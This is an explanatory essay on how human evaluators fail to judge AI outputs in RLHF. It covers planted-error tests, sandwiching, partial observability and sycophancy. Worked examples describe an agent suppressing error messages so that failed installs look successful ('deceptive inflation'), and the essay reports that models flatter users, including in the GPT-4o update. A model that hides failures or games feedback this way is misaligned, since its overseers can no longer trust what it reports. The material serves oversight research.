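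Nobody knows how many errors the unchecked proofs contain. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the total, but that figure includes only problems people had found within about a day, and not all of the revisions fixed false mathematics. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

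Accounts also differ on who caught the sign error. Fakti.bg reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, drawing on *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. If the audit caught it, OpenAI may be able to check the other unformalised proofs the same way. Otherwise, finding the next error may depend on whether a specialist in the relevant area happens to read the proof.

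Specialists have struggled even to decide what to read. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and just one had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the collection, and its response described at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination, so an expert would still have to work out which of the two models is wrong.

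Suppose an evaluator had to choose the better of two of these manuscripts. If both have Lean proofs, both are very probably correct, and the choice depends on novelty, importance and clarity, which Lean doesn't measure. If neither has a proof, perhaps a handful of people could make an informed choice, after days or weeks of work. If only one has a proof, most evaluators would sensibly choose it because it has better evidence, but the other could be equally correct and far more important.

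A Lean proof still requires human judgment, because the computer checks only the formal version and someone has to confirm that it matches the written one. In September, OpenAI published a Lean proof with its solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem. The Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. An evaluator who read only the paper and relied on the Lean proof would have accepted an argument that the computer hadn't checked.

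### Gold labels and planted errors

The most direct way to measure how well evaluators can still judge outputs is to collect gold labels for a sample and count how often the evaluators match them. Jain and colleagues did this with 1,918 sentences from realistic conversations with Gemini. Carefully chosen raters labeled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers scored everyone else against those labels.

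Accuracy alone can be misleading. If 90% of the outputs are right, an evaluator who accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a false positive rate of 100%. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) therefore use a measure that scores right and wrong outputs separately and weights them equally. They also argue that rejecting a right answer during training only withholds a reward, while accepting a wrong one reinforces flawed reasoning in the policy.

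The choice of sample also matters. Jain and colleagues rated single sentences rather than whole answers, partly because good gold labels were easier to collect for sentences. This is sensible, but the test therefore leaves out what makes long answers hard to judge, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from sentences that are each true. Any gold set is likely to favor material that is easier to check, since developers can only include what somebody managed to check. Gold labels can also be wrong. On GPQA, specialists disagreed with the official answer about a third of the time, and some of those disagreements probably arose because the question writer had made a mistake.

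Researchers can partly avoid this problem by inserting mistakes into sound work and counting how many the evaluators find. They already know what is wrong with each output, so they don't need an expert to judge it afterwards. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) did this in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* three papers, each with nine major and five minor inserted errors. On average, reviewers found 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

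These reviewers had relevant expertise and no three-minute limit, yet they missed about two thirds of the major errors. Journal review differs from an RLHF comparison, and a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may see no reason to look for a third. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that work is correct because an expert approved it.

Planted errors can also give an estimate of how many real ones remain. Software engineers have used the calculation for decades:

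estimated real errors = real errors found / share of planted errors found

If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors (60%) and 9 real ones, the estimate is 15 real errors in total, with 6 still in the text. This works only if planted and real errors are equally hard to find. People usually plant mistakes that reviewers know how to look for, and a model may make mistakes that reviewers don't, so the estimate is probably too low for advanced work.

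If evaluators see the original next to the damaged copy, the method also yields comparisons with a known right answer. Because the two versions are equally well written, the test shows whether evaluators can detect the error when nothing else differs. It doesn't show whether they would still choose correctly if the wrong output were more polished, so developers need both kinds of test pairs.

### Sandwiching

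Developers can measure the loss with gold labels and planted errors, but they also want to know whether a method of supervision can make up for it. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to test this that researchers call sandwiching. The model must be more capable at the chosen task than a group of non-experts but less capable than experts, hence the name. One of her examples is medical advice, where a language model may have learned more than the average person knows. The non-experts try to get the best results they can from the model without expert help, and experts grade those results afterwards.

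In a sandwiching experiment, experts don't help supervise the model because the experiment represents a situation in which the model is better than every expert and its developer has no one to ask. The non-experts stand in for humanity, and the experts grade the results, which nobody could do in the real situation.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) put a simple version into practice. The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions to put participants in the position of non-experts. One was MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects from law to physics, only a few of which most people know well. The other was QuALITY, with a time limit too short for participants to read the text properly.

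The researchers used answer keys in place of the experts. They measured how well participants and a language model each did alone, and how well participants did when they could chat with the model before answering. The model often made mistakes, so participants couldn't simply copy its answers. They could ask it for reasons, rephrase the question or point out a contradiction, and then had to decide what to believe.

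Participants with the model did clearly better than participants alone, and roughly ten percentage points better than the model alone. They were still below expert level, which is around 90% on MMLU and 93.5% for unhurried readers on QuALITY. Results like these allow a simple summary of how much a method recovers:

share recovered = (assisted − unassisted) / (expert − unassisted)

If non-experts score 50% alone and 75% with help, and experts score 90%, the method has recovered 62.5% of the loss.

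The result is encouraging, but the experiment leaves out much of what makes RLHF difficult. Participants answered questions, and nobody used their judgements to train the model, so it had no chance to adapt to their weaknesses. Doing better than the model alone is also less impressive if the participants' own knowledge fills the gaps in the model's. Someone who knows some law can do well on a mixed exam with help from a model that knows some physics, but this wouldn't help on a question that neither can answer.

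Later experiments often replace the non-experts with a weaker AI model. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues studied, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of a set of logic puzzles by itself, and the weaker model that judged its answers could solve 12.5%. The puzzles have hidden solutions, so the researchers could score every verdict automatically. Using a model as the judge is much cheaper than hiring people, but it measures the limits of the weaker model, which may differ from those of a human evaluator.

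### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

All of these tests require a known right answer. Developers most want to know how evaluators perform on tasks where nobody knows the right answer, so they have to extrapolate. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic puzzles because they could check the answers, and they call it an untested hypothesis that their findings apply to areas without an automatic check.

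The best case for extrapolating comes from tests at several levels of difficulty. If a method keeps evaluators at 85% accuracy on undergraduate problems, 83% on graduate problems and 81% on research problems, it would be surprising if they fell to 50% on problems slightly beyond the experts. The case against extrapolating is that developers can find and repair a method's failures only while experts can still check the work. After that, failures look the same as successes, so developers don't know what to repair. Some errors could also depend on facts that no human knows yet, and no test with an answer key can include such errors.

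Sandwiching can also be used on fewer and fewer tasks, because it needs experts who are better than the model. On GPQA, there are no longer any. Researchers can still use GPQA's answer key, but they can't switch to a stronger model and have the experts settle disputed answers.

Developers could test evaluators on some work that nobody can check yet by waiting for the answers. They could record evaluators' verdicts on research ideas and score them once someone has run the experiments, or record mathematicians' opinions of the unchecked manuscripts and compare them with Lean's results as OpenAI adds more formal proofs. The sample would be skewed, however, because people are more likely to test ideas that look promising and formalise proofs they already believe.

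## When evaluators see only part of what the model did

A user asks ChatGPT to look something up online, reads the answer and clicks the thumbs-up button. The user never saw the web pages behind the answer, so the rating rests partly on a guess about what they contained. Lang and colleagues use this as an everyday example of partial observability, where the evaluator sees only part of what the model did or of the state it left behind. The same problem arises with coding assistants, because much of their work happens in the background. Even an expert with unlimited time would have to guess without seeing the rest. The evaluators who thought a robot hand was holding an object also had this problem.

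When evaluators see everything and the usual assumptions hold, unlimited comparisons determine the return up to a constant. Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF would learn when evaluators don't see everything. They describe a task as a history, the full sequence of states that the model's work passes through. The evaluator sees only an observation of that history, such as a log file.

### What RLHF learns from a partial view

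Several histories can produce the same log. The evaluator assigns each of them a probability, and these probabilities are the evaluator's belief. The evaluator values the log at the average return of those histories, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the evaluator thinks a log is equally likely to have come from a history with a return of 10 or one with a return of 0, the evaluator values it at 5. The evaluator chooses between two logs by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these averages as the scores.

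Ordinary RLHF ignores the step from log to belief and treats each choice as a verdict on the histories themselves. With unlimited comparisons it therefore learns the following return, up to a constant:

G_obs(history) = sum over all histories h of B(h | log) × G(h)

Here G is the true return, "log" is what the evaluator saw of the history, and B(h | log) is the probability the evaluator assigns to h after seeing the log. In the example above, both histories get a score of 5, although their true returns are 10 and 0.

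Training pushes the policy towards the highest average G_obs, which Lang and colleagues write as J_obs, while developers want the highest average G, written J. A policy raises J by making good histories more likely, and it raises J_obs by making the evaluator believe that good histories happened. Doing the job well is often the best way to raise both, but the examples below show exceptions. DPO has the same problem.

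### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can overrate or underrate a history, and Lang and colleagues define one error for each:

overestimation error E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

At least one of them is zero for any single history, so G_obs − G is always E⁺ − E⁻. Averaging over the histories that a policy produces gives

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

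A policy shows deceptive inflation when its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than those of some reference policy. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive because it fits an earlier definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. That definition doesn't require intent.

Overjustification occurs when a policy has both a lower average underestimation error and a lower J than the reference policy. Giving the evaluator a more accurate picture is usually good, but here it does more harm than good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student's weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour on the past week, the advisor is better informed but has no time left to help.

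Their main theorem, Theorem 4.5, takes the truly best policy as the reference. It assumes that observations are deterministic, so a given history always produces the same log. It also assumes that the truly best policy doesn't maximise J_obs and that the policy RLHF selects doesn't maximise J. Under these assumptions, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof uses the identity above, that J_obs − J equals average E⁺ minus average E⁻. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have a higher average E⁺, a lower average E⁻, or both. A higher average E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower average E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

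The theorem does not estimate how much true return is lost. Developers also cannot tell from the evaluators' errors alone whether RLHF has gone wrong. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which RLHF selects a bad policy that is better than it looks, and another in which it selects the best policy even though evaluators overrate it.

### When hiding an error beats showing it

In the first worked example, an agent installs Nvidia drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. Installing CUDA earns another 10 if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also add "2>/dev/null" to the command, which discards error messages. The log then shows a successful installation but not a failed one. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, so each one loses an extra r points.

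Suppose the log shows the driver installation and has no entry for CUDA. Either the agent stopped after installing the drivers, for a total of 1 point, or it tried to install CUDA, failed, and hid the error. With r = 1, the second history is worth −5. An evaluator who considers both equally likely values the log at −2. A visible failure is worth −4, so hiding the error makes a failure look two points better.

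If the installation succeeds half the time, the agent's three options compare as follows.

| Strategy | True average return | Average return as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. The evaluator overrates that policy by 1.5 points on average but would not overrate the honest installation at all, so this overrating is deceptive inflation.

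More suspicion would help here. If q is the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure after seeing the quiet log, hiding wins whenever

q < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 83%. An evaluator who thinks a hidden failure is four times as likely as an innocent stop still rewards hiding, because even a small chance that the stop was innocent makes the quiet log look better than a certain failure. The threshold doesn't depend on how often the installation succeeds, because hiding affects only whether the evaluator sees a failure.

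Too much suspicion causes a different failure, called overjustification. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, because attempting the installation with errors visible is worth −2.5 on average. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4, attempting the installation with errors hidden at about −2.9, and the visible attempt at −2.5. RLHF therefore selects a policy that attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the visible log shows the evaluator that no failure is hidden. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, attempting the installation is a mistake, and ordinary RLHF makes it at every level of suspicion.

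### When needless logging wins

In the second example, an agent has installed Python and can also install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. By default, the NumPy installation logs only errors, so a success adds nothing to the log. With the "--verbose" option, a success produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Compared with stopping after Python, a silent success is worth 5 points, a success with the long log is worth 4, and a failure is worth −1. The installation again succeeds half the time.

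A quiet log could now mean that NumPy works or that the agent never tried. The table shows the average returns for an evaluator who gives silent success a probability of 10% and for one who gives it 90%.

| Strategy | True | Seen with 10% trust | Seen with 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy, default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy, verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

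A distrustful evaluator ends up with an agent that keeps a verbose log, which lowers the score by half a point on average. Once trust reaches 30%, the evaluator instead gets an agent that doesn't install NumPy but is credited with installing it. Training never selects default logging, even though it is the best option, because an agent that stops after installing Python produces the same quiet log every time without risking a visible failure.

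Under the formal definitions, the agent that stops shows both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It meets the definition of overjustification because the trusting evaluator would have slightly underrated default logging but doesn't underrate stopping. So the term "overjustification" can apply to an agent that has given the evaluator no extra information.

Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator, with many combinations of penalty and belief. The CUDA results matched the theory exactly. The NumPy results matched except in four cases, where the agent used verbose logging instead of skipping the installation as predicted. This confirms the arithmetic, but doesn't show how often real evaluators create such incentives for a language model.

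### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If developers know what the evaluator believes after seeing each log, they can try to infer the true return from the evaluator's choices. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a quiet log means success values it 4.5 points above stopping after Python. Developers who know the 90% figure can divide 4.5 by 0.9 to recover the 5 points that a silent success is worth.

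They also need the value of stopping after installing Python, which never produces a unique log. They can work it out from other logs because the return is a sum of rewards for individual states. Comparing the values of an empty log and one that shows only a failed NumPy attempt shows how much a failure lowers the return. Adding that amount to the value of "Python installed, NumPy failed" gives the value of installing Python alone. All the returns in this example can therefore be recovered, even though two histories share a log.

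Modelling the evaluator's belief correctly isn't enough in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, and no other log helps distinguish the two cases. Suppose both are worth 11 points and the evaluator thinks them equally likely. The evaluator would make the same choices if ordinary success were worth 1 point and success with errors suppressed were worth 21, because the average is still 11. A policy trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors.

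Theorem 5.2 states the general result. From unlimited comparisons and a known belief, developers can recover the return only as

G + G′ + constant

where G′ can be any change that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible log, and that some set of rewards for individual states could produce. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the return as well as they would under full observation. Otherwise more comparisons don't help, and developers have to bring in some other assumption. The choice matters, because in one of the paper's examples some returns that fit all the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

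In a small experiment, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that builds the evaluator's beliefs into the reward model's loss. They tested two settings each of the CUDA and NumPy installation examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings, and the corrected version found it in three. In the fourth, a CUDA setting, the agent kept hiding errors because of the remaining ambiguity. The theory predicts ambiguity in the other CUDA setting too, and they attribute the corrected version's success there to luck. So only the two NumPy settings are evidence that the correction works for the reason the theory gives.

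In practice, developers would know the evaluator's belief only roughly. When there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes an error in the return that is at most proportional to it. But the multiplier can be large if the example is close to being ambiguous. For instance, if evaluators had only 1% trust in a quiet log, developers would have to divide by 0.01, which would multiply any error in the measured value by 100.

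### Beliefs about features instead of whole histories

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an evaluator's belief in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or contains a security vulnerability, because nobody forms a probability distribution over every possible sequence of states on a computer. Each sequence has a true strength for each feature, and the evaluator has an impression of these strengths. The return is the sum of the strengths, each weighted by how much the evaluator values that feature.

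The analysis also covers an evaluator who sees everything but misunderstands it. In one example, an evaluator rates blocks of code that differ in validity, simplicity, syntax errors and vulnerabilities. Only one block contains a vulnerability, and the evaluator doesn't notice it. The ratings therefore don't depend on how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, so a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the feedback perfectly.

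Developers can solve the problem by adding one block with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices. Suppose the evaluator gives 4 points to a plain, valid block and −1 to a similar block with the visible vulnerability. Developers can infer that a vulnerability lowers the score by 5 points, and subtract 5 from the score of the block that the evaluator misjudged. In general, the ambiguity disappears if developers can build the true features of every history by adding and subtracting the evaluator's impressions of the histories the evaluator was shown. The evaluator can be wrong about some outputs, as long as developers know what the evaluator believed about each one.

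That is a lot to know, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. Developers can use a substitute belief model if it "covers" the real one, meaning it can reproduce every pairing of true return and feedback that the real one allows. If the substitute leaves no ambiguity, developers can recover the true return without knowing which features the evaluator has in mind. A more flexible substitute is more likely to cover the real model, but it can also add ambiguity.

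One example of the tradeoff is a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid that the evaluator sees only from below. A substitute that allows any reward for pressing could give +1 to pressing in one arrangement and −1 in its mirror image. Because the two arrangements look the same from below, these rewards cancel, and no feedback can rule them out. The ambiguity disappears if developers assume that mirror images are worth the same, which is reasonable for someone who only wants the button pressed.

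For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from large pretrained models, which may already represent most of the features people care about. They are encouraged by sparse autoencoders, which translate a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret. The proposal is preliminary and the paper is theoretical, so there is no evidence in it yet that such a substitute would cover a real evaluator's beliefs. Most of the theory also assumes that evaluators can state a number for each observation, and an appendix extends it to comparisons only in a special case.

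### How much depends on the assumptions

Both papers treat the evaluator's belief as fixed, but a real evaluator might learn over time that quiet logs often hide failures. Lang and colleagues consider the extreme case of an ideal reasoner who knows which policy produced the log. This evaluator's ratings are correct on average, so J_obs equals J.

That doesn't make the ratings safe to train on, as the CUDA example with a 10% chance of success shows. Suppose the current policy always stops after installing the drivers. An evaluator who knows this correctly values the quiet log at 1 point. But a reward model trained on that rating also gives 1 point to a hidden failure. Attempting the CUDA installation and hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 points, so the policy changes to doing that.

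The evaluator now learns that quiet logs mean hidden failures and lowers their value to −5. After another round of training, the visible attempt looks best at −2.5. Quiet logs no longer appear, so the evaluator sees nothing that would make it less suspicious of them, and the agent ends up with a policy 3.5 points worse than the one it started with. Updating the belief between rounds of training therefore isn't enough alone.

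The assumption that evaluators choose Boltzmann-rationally matters less for the failures than for the correction. An evaluator who always picks the log that seems better would still prefer a quiet log worth −2 to a visible failure worth −4. But the correction requires the exact size of the difference, which comes from inverting the Boltzmann formula. People may also not value a log at its average return. An evaluator who assumed the worst would value the quiet log at −5 and prefer the visible failure, but would also punish an agent for stopping when it should.

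The main theorem assumes deterministic observations, because otherwise RLHF may not learn exactly G_obs. This assumption suits a log file but fits less well when the evaluator sees a random sample of the agent's actions. But Lang and colleagues show that unlimited choices still determine the return if the observations are only noisy versions of the states, in a precise sense, and the evaluator reasons correctly about the noise. Such noise acts like random error, unlike the systematic error caused by a log that always omits the same step.

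The theory also assumes that the model can influence what the evaluator sees only through the state of the environment. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing, but they leave this possibility out of their analysis. Language models often write the summary that the evaluator reads, so real evaluators may be easier to mislead than the theory assumes.

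### Asking the model what happened

Instead of modelling the evaluator's beliefs, developers could let the evaluator ask the model about whatever the log leaves out. If the answers were true, the evaluator would be closer to having a full view of what the model did. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied how to get true answers. Latent knowledge is information that a model has but that doesn't show in its ordinary output.

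The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a vault with a diamond inside and a camera watching it. A model predicts what the camera will show, and to do so it may have to represent what is happening in the vault. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the model may represent the theft even though the image looks normal. Developers want to train a reporter, a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can train it only on cases where they know the answer.

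Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One reports what is true by translating the model's own information into an answer, while the other predicts what a person looking at the camera image would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the image is misleading, which is when the developers need the reporter most. If evaluators label some of these misleading cases, training favours the second reporter, because it reproduces their mistakes.

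The two reporters correspond to G and G_obs. In the CUDA example, the first would report a hidden failure, while the second would give the answer that the evaluator infers from the quiet log. The problem also appears in Lang and Forré's code example, where developers can infer that a vulnerability takes off 5 points but still need to know which block has the vulnerability that the evaluator missed. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the elicitation problem as unsolved. If developers asked the model, they might not have to model the evaluator's belief, but they would have to understand the model's beliefs and translate them into human concepts.

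Developers can sometimes separate the two reporters by using tasks where the developers know more than the evaluator does. They could run installations on a test machine that keeps all the error messages, show the evaluator the shortened log, and train the reporter on the full one. A reporter that imitates this evaluator would then fail, but one that imitates someone reading the full log would pass, and it would give the wrong answer whenever the full log was also misleading.

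## What evaluators reward when they cannot check correctness

When evaluators can't check which answer is correct, they judge by visible features, including length, formatting, citations, a confident tone, and agreement with what the user already believes. The earlier example of a correct answer and a polished one used a single weight for all the features that made the wrong answer attractive.

### Length, citations and formatting

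Researchers usually measure such a preference by adding the feature to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(score(a) − score(b) + w × (feature(a) − feature(b)))

The scores belong to the two models that wrote the answers, and w is the extra advantage that goes with the feature. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this to about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Users asked their own questions, received two anonymous answers and voted for one. For length, w was 0.334, so an answer one unit longer on the paper's normalised scale wins 58% of the time against an answer from an equally strong model. On questions asking for a simple fact, w was 0.156, which corresponds to 54%.

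Answers with more citations also won more often, with a weight of 0.209. To test whether citation quality mattered, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the web page cited for it. Citations that supported the claim had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant citations had one of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users could open the links, but their votes give little sign that they distinguished relevant sources from irrelevant ones.

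These are correlations, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may also contain more useful material. The same project's evidence on formatting is weaker. In 544 comparisons of Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, with citations hidden, users leaned towards the version without search when they wanted a text edited or processed, possibly because it often used headings and lists. The preference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

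### Assertive tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied tone deliberately, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. They gave several language models a hidden instruction to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, who were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked errors in the outputs. The researchers checked a sample of 300 outputs more carefully themselves. The table shows the share of outputs marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals to answer.

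| Tone | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones by error rate in the opposite order from the researchers. They marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious outputs, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones (2.2% against 24.6%). Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. However, the researchers' sample contained only about 60 outputs of each tone, so the assertive outputs may not have been less accurate than the cautious ones.

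Other crowdworkers' ratings of overall quality rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). In a separate set of 900 outputs, a factual error lowered the quality rating much less than a refusal to answer did. Crowdworkers also marked an output as less factual when the researchers had paired it with the wrong prompt, although the prompt doesn't affect whether a statement is true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression that influences all their other judgements. The models in this experiment are long outdated, but the finding is about how people judge outputs.

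### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether evaluators in Anthropic's public comparison data preferred answers that agreed with the user. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then predicted the evaluators' choices from those labels. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

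They then collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared three answers to each prompt. The first agreed with the user as persuasively as possible, and was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a reward model. The second corrected the user without giving reasons, and the third corrected the user and explained why. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

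Crowdworkers without internet access compared answers that agreed with a user's misconception with answers that corrected it and explained why. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers weren't the users being agreed with, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. They more likely found the false answer convincing or already believed it.

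Later work suggests that the preference for agreement is real but fairly small, and often justified. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to rate over 41,000 examples from three preference datasets on a scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie in agreeableness.

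Many of the positive gaps came from users who were right, and a model should agree with a valid claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery and models learn it from them. They didn't train models on these datasets, though, so they couldn't measure how a gap of this size affects a model.

### How a preference for agreement reaches the model

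*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a formal account of that step. Take a prompt that states a false claim, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. For each pair with one answer of each kind, let P be the share of evaluators who prefer the agreeing one. The bias in the labels is

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

over the pairs that the starting model would produce. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the logarithm for each pair is exactly the difference in reward between the two answers. B is therefore the lead in average reward that agreeing answers have over corrections. If evaluators choose agreement 60% of the time on every such pair, the lead is 0.4 points.

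With β at 0.5, training on such a lead multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.2, the same factor as for the polished answer in the earlier example. A starting model that agrees with the false claim 20% of the time would agree 36% of the time after training, while one that agrees 1% of the time would rise to about 2%. The same biased labels therefore add more errors on questions where the starting model already agrees with the false claim fairly often.

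Agreeing answers can win a majority of votes in most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose an agreeing answer gets 55% of the votes against each of nine corrections but only 5% against a tenth. Its average log-odds of being preferred are then −0.11, so the corrections have the higher average reward.

How strongly developers train a model also matters, because the result of strong training depends more on the highest-scoring answers than on average scores. Suppose all corrections score 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.5, and one in ten is charming enough to score 2. Agreeing answers score lower on average, so weak training (β = 5) would slightly reduce agreement, from 20% to 19%. Strong training (β = 0.5) would raise it to 59% by making the few charming answers much more common.

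The paper tests this account on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, agreement with the user's error increased on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and decreased on the others. Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed effects. Selecting answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy.

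Replacing human evaluators with AI judges can introduce the same bias through the grading instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values likely to encourage agreement and had a language model write grading criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong. After 1,000 training steps, small Llama models trained on criteria for the selected values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on criteria for the opposite values. This gap of 3 points was up from 0.3 after ten steps. For 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions, so the experiment shows that grading criteria can cause this bias but not how often they do.

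### Users and paid annotators

A user who clicks thumbs-up asked for the answer but may not yet know whether it works. A paid annotator usually has less at stake, but developers can tell annotators to check facts and pay them for the time. Users, however, know what they meant by the prompt. When three experts judged 100 response pairs from *Search Arena*, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties.

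*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that models become more sycophantic when people label answers to their own prompts, because people with a misconception tend to prefer answers that share it. The datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied allow a rough comparison. Crowdworkers labeled HH-RLHF, choosing the more helpful answer as if they had written the request, while real users labeled Chatbot Arena. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

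| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On invalid moral claims, users rewarded agreement much more than either group of annotators did. As the stakes of the conversation rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points among users and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers. But these crowdworkers' overall gap was slightly larger than the users', and the datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the comparison is partly consistent with the conjecture but does not really test it. Evaluators who are told to check can also still be inaccurate, as were the crowdworkers who missed most errors in assertive outputs.

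### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

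Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it trusted the users' response over the testers' concerns. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

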